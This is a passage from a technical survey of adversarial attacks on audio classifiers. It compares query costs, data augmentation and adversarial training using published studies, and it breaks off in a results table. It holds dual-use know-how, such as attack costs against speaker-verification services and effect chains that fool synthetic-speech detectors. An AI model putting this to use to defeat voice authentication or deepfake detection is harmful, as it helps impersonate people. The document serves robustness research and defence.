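Query-only attacks also make random choices, so an attack that fails with one seed can succeed with another. Tariolle and Yger used one seed in their main experiments, then checked five and found that the results held. Even with fixed seeds, a success rate measured on 100 sounds has a sampling error of roughly 6 percentage points either way if the rate is 90%, and 10 points if it is 40%. A difference of a few points between two models could easily be due to chance.

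The studies by Suya and colleagues and by Tariolle and Yger used only image classifiers. Their arguments about measurement apply equally to audio, but their query counts don't transfer.

### Time, fees and shared work

How long an attack takes depends on the time per query as well as the number of queries. In closed-set attacks in 2019, FAKEBOB made about as many queries on the i-vector system as on the x-vector system, but took 47 minutes on the first, at about 0.46 seconds per query, and 10 minutes on the second, at about 0.10 seconds per query. A defence that slows the model therefore makes the attack take longer even when the attacker needs no more queries.

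The number of steps matters when a service accepts several sounds at once. The 50 trial sounds in a FAKEBOB step don't depend on one another, so the attacker can send them together and make 2,000 queries in 40 rounds. In Square Attack, each change usually depends on the answer to the previous query, so 2,000 queries may take 2,000 rounds.

The attacker's own computing can also take longer than the queries. Suya and colleagues compared two label-only attacks on images: RayS and an attack using Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to all previous answers before choosing each query. The Bayesian attack succeeded more often with few queries, but RayS did much better in the same running time, so the better choice depends on whether the attacker is short of queries or time.

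For attacks that run on the attacker's own substitute models, Suya and colleagues recommend comparing running time instead of steps, and continuing each attack until its success rate stops rising. One such attack, MIDI-FGSM, did slightly worse than another, SMI-FGSM, after the same number of steps. But it ran almost twice as fast, and did better when both had 30 minutes per batch of images.

If a remote service charged one cent per query, the average numbers of queries above would cost $19 per sound for model A and $63 for model B. At one query per second, they would take 32 minutes and 105 minutes. An attacker can attract less attention by waiting longer between queries, as Chen and colleagues suggest for their attack on Talentedsoft's service. That attack averages about 2,500 queries, which would take about seven hours at one query every ten seconds. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker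 who has the model on their own machine, encrypted inside a secure part of the processor. This attacker can't read the weights but can query the model as often as they like without paying fees.

An attacker using FAKEBOB needs to estimate a system's acceptance threshold only once, and can then reuse the estimate for every voice they try on that system. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, count this kind of reuse as part of efficiency and say that an efficient attack should extend quickly to many recordings or models.

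Universal noise benefits the most from spreading queries over many recordings. If the attacker uses $C$ queries to find one pattern, adds it to $n$ recordings and succeeds on a share $s$ of them, each success takes $C/(sn)$ queries. Reif and colleagues' pattern for Wav2Vec took about 30,000 queries and, in the best of ten repeats, disrupted 86% of recordings. Over 1,000 recordings, that is about 35 queries per success. But an attacker who has to run all ten repeats to find the best pattern uses 300,000 queries, or about 350 per success. For a single recording, a separate search would almost certainly need fewer queries.

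## Training on augmented audio

Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training recordings, is one of the easiest ways to change how a classifier responds to altered sound. Developers use it mainly to improve accuracy on new recordings, and any extra work it causes an attacker is a side effect. Randomly altering sounds while the model is in use is a separate defence.

### The usual augmentations

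Most audio classifiers learn from some combination of these changes:

- A time shift moves the sound earlier or later. Moving the spoken "yes" by 100 milliseconds shifts it by 1,600 samples. Some software rolls the clip, so that samples pushed off one end reappear at the other.
- A speed change plays the recording faster or slower, which also raises or lowers its pitch. Time stretching changes the duration but keeps the pitch, and pitch shifting does the opposite. Latif, Rana and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Architecture Enhancing Robustness to Noise, Adversarial Attacks, and Cross-corpus Setting*, made two extra copies of each recording, at 0.9 and 1.1 times the original speed.
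- A gain change multiplies every sample by the same number. Doubling them adds 6 dB.
- Added noise can be hiss, traffic, music or other people talking. *Adversarial Data Augmentation for Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) describes a recipe that adds three copies of each recording, one with noise, one with music and one with speech in the background, and so quadruples the training data.
- Reverberation adds the echoes of a room.
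- SpecAugment hides random bands of frequencies and random stretches of time in the spectrogram. Hiding 8 of the 64 mel bands and 10 of the 61 windows in the spoken "yes" removes about 27% of its values.

Mixup blends two training sounds and also blends their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\, x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\, y_j.$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are two sounds or their spectrograms, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, each a list with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The software draws $\lambda$ from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution, which is uniform between 0 and 1 when $\alpha$ is 1 and gives mostly values near 0 or 1 when $\alpha$ is small. With $\lambda = 0.7$, a clip of "yes" and a clip of "no" become a sound in which "yes" is louder, and the network has to learn to score it 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no".

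The other augmentations assume that the label stays correct after the change, but whether it does depends on the task. Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2021), in *Best Practices for Noise-Based Augmentation to Improve the Performance of Emotion Recognition*, asked listeners whether altered speech still carried the same emotion. Background noise rarely changed the emotion they heard, even when it was loud. But changing the pitch altered how energetic the speaker sounded in 22 to 29% of clips, so a classifier trained on such copies would learn some wrong labels. Likewise, if an attack alters the emotion that people hear, the classifier may be right to change its label, and the attack shouldn't count as a success.

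### A slower attack and a blocked attack

Augmentation could make an attack harder by increasing the margin the attacker must overcome or by making the scores less sensitive to changes in the audio. A simplified model shows how these effects combine.

Suppose the margin changes linearly with the audio samples, and let $g_i$ be its gradient for sample $i$. A white-box attacker moves every sample by $\eta$ in whichever direction lowers the margin. After $n$ steps, the starting margin $M_0$ has fallen to

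$$M_n = M_0 - n\,\eta\,G, \qquad G = \sum_i |g_i|, \qquad n\,\eta \leq \varepsilon.$$

The table compares three invented keyword classifiers, with $\varepsilon = 0.002$ and $\eta = 0.0004$, so the attacker reaches the perturbation limit after five steps. The scores are taken before the softmax, so the margins can be larger than one.

| Classifier | Starting margin | Summed gradient $G$ | Drop per step | Largest possible drop | Steps needed |
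|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 3.9 | 5,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 2 |
| Gentler | 5 | 3,000 | 1.2 | 6 | 5 |
| Flat | 3 | 500 | 0.2 | 1 | Cannot succeed |

The gentler classifier slows the attack, but the attack still succeeds on the last step. The flat classifier has the smallest margin of the three, but it is the only one that blocks the attack. Its margin is still 2 after five steps, and more steps or queries cannot lower it without exceeding the limit.

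$M_0/G$ is the smallest change that fools the classifier when the attacker moves every sample by the same amount. It is 0.0008 for the steep classifier, 0.0017 for the gentler one and 0.006 for the flat one. An attack can succeed only if this number is below $\varepsilon$, so at a limit of 0.01 even the flat classifier would fail. A larger margin doesn't help if the gradient grows in proportion. If training doubled all the scores, for example, the margin and the gradient would both double, and the attack would need as many steps as before.

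Each step takes more work for a query-only attacker and is less effective. With 50 noise directions per step on a one-second clip, a signed step lowers the margin about 6% as much as a white-box step does. Ignoring the perturbation limit, the attacker would need roughly 33 steps, or 1,650 queries, against the steep classifier and 70 steps, or 3,500 queries, against the gentler one. The limit would raise both numbers, because many audio samples would drift to it in the wrong direction, and it could stall the attack unless the attacker took smaller steps.

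In an experiment limited to 3,000 queries, the attack might therefore fail against both the gentler and the flat classifier, even though it would succeed against the gentler one with more queries. Real networks also aren't linear, so a classifier can be flat around the original sound and steep a little further away.

### Why random changes miss most directions

Random noise hardly tests a classifier in the directions an attacker uses. If the steep classifier's gradient is spread evenly over the 16,000 samples, at about 0.31 each, an attacker who moves every sample by 0.002 in the best direction lowers the margin by 10. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically moves by 0.002 × 0.31 × √16,000, or about 0.08. Adding noise this faint to the training copies would have almost no effect on what the network learns.

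Louder noise, with a typical amplitude of 0.1 (as loud as speech at a normal level), moves the steep classifier's margin by about 4 in either direction and changes the label roughly one time in six. Suppose the developer trains on such noise until it changes the label only about 2% of the time. The margin is then twice the typical effect of the noise, and $M_0/G$ is 2 × 0.1/√16,000, or 0.0016. A white-box attacker needs four steps instead of two but still stays within the limit of 0.002. So a classifier can usually keep its label under noise as loud as the speech, yet change it after a chosen change that is about 50 times quieter.

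The attack is harder if only a few samples have large gradients, because the attacker then gains less from changing the others. With the same gradient on 5% of the samples and zero on the rest, $M_0/G$ would be about 0.007, and the attack would fail.

Measurements on real classifiers show a similar gap between random and chosen changes. Subramanian and colleagues added white noise 20 dB below the signal to sound-event recordings and got a wrong label 21% of the time. A white-box attack that took a single gradient step succeeded 31% of the time at the same loudness. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which refine the change over many steps, each succeeded more than 99% of the time across the five classifiers, with average perturbations 42 to 56 dB below the signal. The noise was therefore at least 12 times larger in amplitude than the average perturbations from these two attacks.

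Shifts, stretches and gain changes are large but cover even fewer directions. A 10-millisecond shift changes nearly every sample in a clip, but it has only one parameter. A classifier that gives the same score for every shift is therefore reliable along one curve in a 16,000-dimensional space. SpecAugment adds only two parameters per mask, its position and width. Mixup adds many more directions, one towards every other training sound, but an attacker doesn't need to make a "yes" resemble a recording of "no".

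The benefits of augmentation don't always carry over to other natural changes either. Jaiswal and Mower Provost found that noise 20 dB below the speech cut an emotion classifier's recall for energy level from 67% to about 35%, close to guessing among three levels. Training on noisy speech helped with some kinds of noise, but performance still dropped on kinds missing from the training data.

### Evidence on steps and gradient computations

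No published study seems to have trained the same audio classifier with and without augmentation and then counted the queries a query-only attack needed against each version. Comparisons of augmentation usually measure only accuracy on ordinary recordings. *Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Audio Augmentation for Keyword Spotting* (2024), for example, compares the accuracy and training time of keyword classifiers trained with SpecAugment and without any augmentation. The available evidence on how augmentation changes attack effort comes from white-box attacks, and the most detailed comparison used speech transcribers.

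In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four speech recognition models on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, once without augmentation, once with speed changes of 5% either way, and once with background noise and reverberation as well. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings per version, with a chosen target sentence and up to 3,000 steps. The table gives what appears to be the average number of steps before the first success, with the attack success rate in brackets.

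| Transcriber | No augmentation | Speed changes | Speed, noise and reverberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 155 (100%) | 343 (99.6%) | 158 (100%) |
| Seq2seq, 5,000 word pieces | 454 (88.3%) | 323 (86.0%) | 479 (74.0%) |
| Seq2seq, 1,000 word pieces | 107 (98.3%) | 113 (99.6%) | 186 (96.0%) |
| Transformer | 19 (100%) | 18 (100%) | 20 (100%) |

Pizzi and colleagues conclude that noise augmentation makes transcribers harder to attack, but the table supports this for only two of the four transcribers. Against the seq2seq model with 1,000 word pieces, the full set of augmentations raised the number of steps by almost three quarters. Against the one with 5,000, it raised the number by only 6%, but many more attacks failed. If the averages leave out failures, counting each failure as 3,000 steps would raise them from 454 to about 750 without augmentation and from 479 to about 1,130 with it,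 so augmentation would increase the number of steps by about half. With augmentation, attacks on both models also had to be about 3 dB louder.

These were also the two models that augmentation helped most with ordinary noise. Their word error rates on noisy speech fell from 20% to 12% and from 21% to 14%, while those of the other two, the wav2vec and transformer models, hardly changed. Those two relied more on parts already trained on other data, which may be why augmentation helped them less. These results suggest that augmentation slows an attack when it changes how the model responds to noise.

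For wav2vec, speed changes alone more than doubled the number of steps, to 343, but adding noise and reverberation returned it to its original level. Each result seems to come from one trained model, so the jump may simply reflect how that training run turned out. The architecture mattered more than the augmentation, since every version of the transformer failed within about 20 steps.

In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) studied sound-event classifiers, which makes their evidence closer to the question, but it is much less precise. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on spectrograms of UrbanSound8K, ESC-50 and a ten-class subset of ESC-50. For each recording, they added four altered copies, which the paper describes as pitch-shifted in one passage and time-stretched in another. They then ran six white-box attacks that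 changed the spectrograms, and counted the gradient computations.

When Esmaeilpour and colleagues trained without augmentation, the attacks needed fewer gradient computations to reach about the same success. The difference appeared mainly in JSMA, which changes a few chosen spectrogram values, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They don't report how large the reduction was. With augmentation, JSMA took about 90 to 800 gradient computations and Carlini and Wagner's attack about 1,100 to 4,900, depending on the dataset and the type of spectrogram.

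The choice of audio representation can also change how much computation an attack needs. On UrbanSound8K, Carlini and Wagner's attack took 2,800 to 3,800 gradient computations against classifiers that used MFCCs and 4,700 to 4,900 against classifiers that used wavelets, an alternative to the Fourier transform.

### Evidence on accuracy under attack

Latif and colleagues measured accuracy under attack instead of counting steps. They trained networks to recognise four emotions in IEMOCAP, a collection of acted conversations, using speed changes, mixup, both or neither as augmentation. They attacked the spectrograms with a perturbation limit of 0.08, once with a single step along the sign of the gradient (FGSM) and once with repeated steps (BIM). The table shows their best network's recall, averaged over the four emotions. Guessing would give 25%.

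| Training | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 35.2% | 32.8% |
| Speed changes | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Mixup | 41.4% | 34.8% |
| Speed changes and mixup | 44.0% | 37.4% |

Augmentation helped against both attacks, but about half as much against the stronger one. The other three networks followed the same pattern, gaining 8 to 9 percentage points under FGSM and 5 to 6 under BIM. Without an attack or augmentation, the best network's recall was 64.1%, so even the best augmented version lost most of its advantage over guessing when under attack. Latif and colleagues don't report how augmentation affected recall on the unaltered recordings, so some of the gain under attack could come from the network being better at recognising emotions in general.

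The networks trained on augmented audio also did better in traffic, cafeteria and other background noise, although neither speed changes nor mixup adds noise of that kind. With noise as loud as the speech, the best network's recall rose from 24.4% to 34.2%. The improvement was 6 to 10 percentage points across the three noise levels tested, compared with under 5 against BIM. The benefit therefore carried over to new kinds of change, but least to changes that an attacker had chosen over several steps.

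Mixup had the opposite effect in an experiment on images. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) describes training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the share of augmented images varied from none to all, and three repeats of each setting. The researchers attacked each network with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in repeated gradient steps and brings the change back within a set limit whenever it gets too large. The attacks used two limits, with 10 and 100 steps at each.

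Mixup reduced ordinary errors but increased errors under all four attacks. Flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes reduced ordinary errors more, and did not increase errors under the 10-step attacks. Under stronger attacks with 100 steps, errors rose with the share of augmented images for these changes too, though mixup was still worse.

The study also tested 1,000 random points at a fixed distance around each image and counted how often the label changed. Networks trained with a lot of mixup changed labels more often than the others, so they were less stable even in random directions. This may be because mixup trains the network to lower its score for the true class steadily on the way to another image. Without mixup, the score could stay high for most of the way and then drop suddenly, leaving a wider area around the original where the label stays the same.

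A weak attack can't fully explain why mixup helped in one study and hurt in the other, because on images the gap between mixup and the other augmentations was widest under the weaker attacks. The two studies also used different networks, data and perturbation limits, and emotion recognition started from much lower accuracy. Latif and colleagues' result is more directly relevant to audio, but the image experiment shows that better ordinary accuracy doesn't guarantee better accuracy under attack. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, also found no benefit on images from adding mixup to adversarial training.

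Mixup probably doesn't stop strong white-box attacks on sound-event classifiers either. Subramanian and colleagues attacked five classifiers from entrants to a 2018 challenge in which most of the leading models had trained with mixup. DeepFool and the untargeted version of Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled these classifiers almost every time. The experiment included no matching classifiers trained without mixup, so it can't show whether mixup made those two attacks slower or louder, or helped against the single-step and targeted attacks, which failed more often.

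### Everyday effects chosen by search

An attacker can also search among the everyday effects that developers use for augmentation, as Müller and colleagues did to test Resemble AI's synthetic speech detector. In one chain, simulating a room raised the score for "synthetic" by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, automatic volume control added 0.13, and MP3 compression added 0.51. The order of effects can also matter, because noise added before MP3 compression uses part of the limited data rate and leaves less for the speech, which doesn't happen when the noise is added afterwards.

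There are about 1.3 million possible chains of three effects, so random augmentation would rarely produce the few most damaging ones. Resemble AI adds the damaging chains to the detector's training data, retrains the detector and runs the search again. This method falls between augmentation and adversarial training, because Resemble AI chooses effects based on the detector's errors but runs the search between rounds of training. Müller and colleagues give no results from before and after retraining, so the benefit is unknown.

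In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They attacked two well-known audio networks, the transformer PaSST and the convolutional network CNN14, by strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, as a different microphone or room might. They trained the networks on ESC-50, SpeechCommands and NSynth, a collection of about 306,000 musical instrument notes. Training included SpecAugment, rolling, gain changes and mixup.

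The filter has one number $h_i$ for each mel band, and the attacker multiplies the whole band by that number. Every $h_i$ starts at 1, which changes nothing, and has to stay between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. The white-box version updates the filter by

$$h_i \leftarrow \text{clip}\Big(h_i + \alpha\, \text{sign}\Big(\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{i,t}}\Big)\Big),$$

where $x_{i,t}$ is the filtered spectrogram's value in band $i$ and window $t$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $L$ is the loss that the network minimised in training, which the attacker now tries to raise. The update adds up the gradient over time because the same filter applies throughout the recording. The exact derivative would also weight each term by the original value in that window. The published formula leaves this out, so a more exact attack might do even better.

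Dettmer and colleagues compared the gradient-based attack with a random search over filters within the same limits. They trained five networks with different random seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset. Both methods lowered accuracy, but the gradient-based attack caused significantly more errors in every combination except CNN14 on NSynth. Accuracy fell substantially even with small values of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker could erase the sound by setting every band to zero, but neither method reliably found this solution.

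The random search is the most relevant to query-only attacks because it needs no gradients. A score-based attacker could also estimate the filter's gradient fairly well, since the filter has only 64 numbers for CNN14 and 128 for PaSST. By the earlier formula, an estimate from 50 noise directions would have a cosine with the true gradient of about 0.67 for CNN14 and 0.53 for PaSST, compared with 0.06 for a waveform of 16,000 samples. Dettmer and colleagues attacked spectrograms, but an ordinary equaliser could apply a similar filter to the sound itself. They don't report how many filters the random search tried, so the number of queries is unknown.

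They also didn't train any networks without augmentation. Augmentation may have made both searches slower or less successful, but it did not stop them. Rolling and gain changes probably wouldn't help much, because rolling moves the sound in time and gain changes affect all frequencies equally. SpecAugment alters individual bands, but it removes whole blocks of them instead of raising some and lowering others.

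Training on the filters worked better. Dettmer and colleagues ran the attack during PaSST's training, with ten limits from 0.1 to 1, and tested each network against the same kind of attack. Accuracy under attack improved on all three datasets, even when the training limit was very small, but it declined when the attacker's limit exceeded the training limit. Networks trained with larger limits also lost some accuracy on unaltered sounds. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because it had only 1,200 training clips. On the two larger datasets, running the attacks on every batch made training take up to ten times as long.

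## Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the developer has to rerun the attack on every batch, because a perturbation that fools the model now may not fool it after its weights are updated.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make the loss small on the training recordings. The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. If the model gives the label "yes" a probability of 0.62 for a recording of "yes", the loss is 0.48. If an attack lowers that probability to 0.20, the loss rises to 1.61.

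Adversarial training replaces the loss on each of the $n$ recordings with the largest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{|\delta| \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x_i+\delta,\ y_i).$$

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner step uses a white-box attack to perturb one recording so that the classifier's loss is as high as possible, and the outer step trains the classifier to minimize that loss. Madry and colleagues set out this formulation for image classifiers in 2018, and most later versions build on it.

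The linear model used above for augmentation shows why this should help. An attacker who moves every sample by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin from $M_0$ to $M_0 - \varepsilon G$, where $G$ is the summed size of the gradient. With two classes, the largest possible loss is then

$$\ln\big(1 + e^{-(M_0 - \varepsilon G)}\big).$$

Training can reduce the loss on the worst altered sound only by raising the margin or lowering $G$, which together determine whether the attack succeeds. At $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the steep classifier, with a margin of 3.9 and a $G$ of 5,000, has a loss of 0.02 on the original sound and 6.1 on the worst altered one. Random noise of the same size would leave the loss near 0.02.

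Developers cannot compute the inner maximum exactly for a real network, so they approximate it with the perturbation their attack finds. If that attack is weak, the model learns to resist weaker attacks than those it will face.

### One training batch

In their 2022 study of defences for speaker recognition, Chen and colleagues used ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) as the inner attack. One batch runs as follows:

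1. Take 128 recordings and their labels.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every audio sample.
3. Move each sample by a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the attack has taken ten steps.
5. Compute the loss on the altered recordings, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
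6. Update the weights once, discard the altered recordings and take the next batch.

A sample can reach the limit in five steps of $\varepsilon/5$, the step size they used in most of their own attacks. The other five steps let it move back if its gradient has changed sign on the way.

Each batch needs ten gradients for the attack and one for the weights, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as usual. Chen and colleagues trained on 25,652 recordings for 300 passes, which adds about 77 million gradient computations, counting one per recording and step. Many developers instead use the single-step attack FGSM, which only about doubles the usual computation, but the model may then learn to resist little besides that attack.

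### Changes chosen to improve ordinary accuracy

Developers sometimes use adversarial training without an attacker in mind. Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018), in *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, used a one-step version to help a speech recognizer cope with noise and unfamiliar microphones. After each ordinary batch, they moved every input feature by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raised the loss, then trained on the altered batch as well. They chose $\varepsilon$ for its effect on ordinary word errors and tested the recognizer on noisy recordings, not on attacks.

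Their experiment also separates the benefit of choosing the direction of the change from the benefit of having more data. The test recordings came from Aurora-4, a set of read sentences with added noise and a change of microphone. Their best transcriber trained without altered copies got 9.70% of the words wrong. Training on copies with every feature moved up or down at random lowered this to 9.48%, and training on copies moved by the same amount along the gradient lowered it to 8.50%. The gain was all on difficult recordings, while errors on clean speech from the main microphone rose slightly, from 2.86% to 3.08%.

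*Maximum-Entropy Adversarial Audio Augmentation for Keyword Spotting*, by Ye, Ciccarelli and Kulis at Amazon, moves further from adversarial training by replacing the loss with the entropy of the model's output:

$$E = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad x_{\text{aug}} = x + \text{clip}(\nabla_x E,\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon).$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely, so the change makes the model less certain without favouring a wrong answer. An attacker wants the model to clearly favour one wrong class, which would lower the entropy again. If a keyword detector already misclassifies a clip, raising the entropy moves the clip back towards the correct label. The method therefore doesn't search for the worst case, although it uses the same techniques as such a search.

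The entropy method altered each batch with probability one half. Ye and colleagues trained detectors for the word "Computer" on 10,000 recordings and compared how often they responded to other sounds at a fixed rate of missed keywords. The false accept rate was 3.6% without augmentation, 2.4% with the entropy method, 2.2% with SpecAugment and 1.9% with the entropy method followed by SpecAugment. Gains on public data were smaller. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 90.9% on SpeechCommands and from 56.6% to 58.1% on ESC-50. Both gains are close to the variation between training runs or test splits.

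They also tried choosing the changes based on the loss, as in standard adversarial training, but this did not beat SpecAugment. They did not attack any of the detectors, so it is unknown whether the entropy method makes attacks harder.

### A speaker-recognition model before and after

The 2022 study by Chen and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on query-only attacks. They trained AudioNet, a convolutional network, to tell 251 LibriSpeech readers apart, once normally and once adversarially, using the ten-step attack above. They then attacked both versions on the same 2,887 test recordings. They could not include their i-vector system in this comparison because its training doesn't use speaker labels.

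Every attack except Kenansville had a perturbation limit of 0.002, presumably the same as in training. Kenansville removes weak parts of the sound and has no such limit. FAKEBOB was allowed about 60,000 queries per recording, SirenAttack 225,000 and Kenansville 30. The table shows the share of recordings that each version still labelled correctly.

| Attack | Access | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
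|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.06% | 95.67% |
| FGSM, 1 step | White-box | 19.61% | 75.20% |
| PGD, 10 steps | White-box | 0% | 58.19% |
| PGD, 100 steps | White-box | 0% | 53.83% |
| FAKEBOB | Score-based | 0.35% | 85.63% |
| SirenAttack | Score-based | 0.38% | 86.73% |
| Kenansville | Label-only | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Adversarial training raised the number of recordings the model still identified correctly under each of FAKEBOB and SirenAttack from about ten to nearly 2,500. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered speech by 3.4 percentage points, increasing the number of misidentified recordings from 27 to 125.

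Against white-box attacks, the benefit was smaller and depended on the attack's settings. On a random 1,000 of the recordings, accuracy fell to 47.0% when Chen and colleagues used 100 steps of $\varepsilon/40$ instead of $\varepsilon/5$. They suggest that smaller steps keep the attack from swinging back and forth between directions.

They also ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that has no perturbation limit and searches for the quietest change that works. It fooled both models on every recording, but the average signal-to-noise ratio fell from 56 dB with ordinary training to 37 dB with adversarial training, so the change had to be about nine times larger in amplitude. Many listeners would probably still not notice a change at 37 dB.

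### Why Kenansville still worked

The Kenansville attack failed on only one of 2,887 recordings, both before and after adversarial training. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difference between Kenansville, which processes the signal to remove parts of it, and the attack that produced their training examples, which adds a small, optimised perturbation.

The size of the change is probably at least as important. On their i-vector system, Kenansville's changes were only 8.7 dB below the speech, compared with about 31 dB for FAKEBOB. For speech with a typical amplitude of 0.1, that is about 0.037 per sample, or 18 times the limit of 0.002. The min-max objective covers only perturbations within the limit, so the model was never trained to resist one this large. Dettmer and colleagues saw a milder form of the same effect with filters that exceeded their training limit.

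Chen and colleagues also trained on Kenansville's output, but this did not help against Kenansville and badly reduced accuracy on unaltered voices. They suggest that it did not help because Kenansville stops close to the decision boundary, so its recordings are poor approximations to the inner maximum. They also suggest that accuracy fell because the distortion may be so large that training on it harms what the model learns about normal speech.

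The attack that the training failed to stop also needed by far the fewest queries, at most 30 per recording. However, its changes are loud, so an attacker who needs a recording that sounds untouched might not be able to use it.

### From accuracy to queries

The 0.35% and 85.63% figures come from the same budget, so the rise between them doesn't measure how many more queries FAKEBOB needs. Chen and colleagues don't report how many queries the successful attacks used. Each could have finished after one step of 300 queries or near the end of the budget.

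Among recordings labelled correctly before the attack, FAKEBOB succeeded on about 99.6% with ordinary training and 10.5% with adversarial training. The table counts each failed attack as using the full 60,000 queries.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean queries per recording | 500 to 60,000 | 54,000 to 60,000 |
| Queries per successful example | 500 to 60,000 | 510,000 to 570,000 |

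For an attacker who always uses the full query budget, adversarial training therefore multiplied the average number of queries per success by at least 8.5, and possibly by more than 1,000. The published accuracies are consistent with any figure in that range.

FAKEBOB might also fool the adversarially trained model more often with more queries or a better estimate of the gradient. The model's accuracy was 53.83% under PGD and 85.63% under FAKEBOB, so at least 31.8% of all the recordings have an adversarial example within the perturbation limit that FAKEBOB did not find.

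For other recordings, more effort may not help the attacker. Going from 10 to 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points, which suggests that adversarial training blocks many attacks at this limit instead of slowing them down. Tariolle and Yger's query-only attacks on an adversarially trained image classifier suggest the same, since most of them succeeded early or not at all. But a white-box attack can get stuck, as the gain from smaller steps shows, so a failed search doesn't prove that no adversarial example exists.

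Plotting attack success against the number of queries for both versions of AudioNet would largely show how the change in training affects the number of queries an attack needs. Researchers could do this without extra queries by recording when each attack first succeeds. *MixedTruth* reports similar label-only results at three query budgets, but for only one detector, so they can't show the effect of a change in training.

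An audio test would also need a variety of attacks, because an attacker with a good substitute model might find adversarial examples that FAKEBOB missed. *RobustBlack* (2024) describes a broader test of this kind on images, with 13 black-box attacks on one adversarially trained network, 5,000 images and a perturbation limit of 4/255. Some of these attacks use substitute models to save queries.

### Environmental sounds

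Alfonso Sallo, Esmaeilpour and Cardinal (2020), in *Adversarially Training for Audio Classifiers*, tested six image networks adapted to sound: GoogLeNet, AlexNet, VGG-16 and three sizes of ResNet. They used UrbanSound8K and ESC-50, enlarged with pitch-shifted copies, and turned each sound into four kinds of image: a Fourier spectrogram, a wavelet spectrogram and two that added features describing harmony. This gave 48 combinations of network, input and dataset.

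Adversarial training used one-step FGSM examples because stronger attacks would have taken too much time and memory. The evaluation then used five white-box attacks and one query-only attack, which estimates gradients with NES over up to 500 iterations. All six attacks altered the spectrograms, not the audio.

Before adversarial training, the researchers gave each attack as many steps and as large a perturbation as it needed to exceed a success score of 90%, measured as the area under a curve of attack success. Against the adversarially trained networks, with the overall length of the perturbation capped at 3, the average score was between 49% and 59%. AlexNet usually did best. The average covers all six attacks, so it doesn't measure how well the training worked against the query-only attack alone.

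When Alfonso Sallo and colleagues removed the cap on perturbation size, the attacks' success rate passed 90% again on every network. That rate means little by itself, since an attacker with no limit could replace a dog bark with a siren. The increase in perturbation size is more useful. Perturbations had to be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large as on the ordinary networks, and about twice as large on average. The attacks also needed more gradient computations, but the paper doesn't give a count.

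This doubling is much smaller than the ninefold increase on AudioNet. One-step training may be part of the reason, although the tasks, networks and attacks also differed, and the attack on AudioNet changed the waveform. Ordinary accuracy also fell much more than on AudioNet. It dropped by 7 to 29%, apparently in percentage points, with the larger losses mostly in networks that used the harmony features. ResNet-56 had the highest accuracy on UrbanSound8K before adversarial training, at 91.4%, and lost 26 points.

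### Birds recorded in other conditions

Adversarial training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025), Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues trained networks on recordings that each focus on one bird. They tested the networks on continuous recordings from fixed microphones at seven sites, where species overlap and wind, insects and equipment add noise. Both the ordinary and the adversarial training included time shifts, background noise, gain changes, masking and mixup, so the comparison shows what adversarial training adds to augmentation.

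Their objective differs from the basic one. For each recording, they minimised

$$L\big(f(x),\, y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, L\big(f(x+\delta),\, f(x)\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered sound, and the second penalises it for changing its answer when the sound changes. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which weights the two equally. They also perturbed the network's weights slightly during training, so that it would settle where small changes to the weights matter little. A single FGSM step produced $\delta$, with a limit of 0.1 standard deviations per spectrogram value, probably about 1.3 decibels.

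The networks were ConvNeXt, a standard convolutional network, and AudioProtoPNet, which uses the same core but classifies a sound by comparing it with learned examples of each species. Heinrich and colleagues mainly report mean average precision, which is 1 if, for every species, each clip that contains it scores higher than every clip that doesn't. Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips in which the highest-scoring species is present. The last three columns show a robustness score under ten-step white-box attacks.

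| Network | Training | Mean average precision | Top-1 accuracy | Robustness, ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.38 | 56% | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
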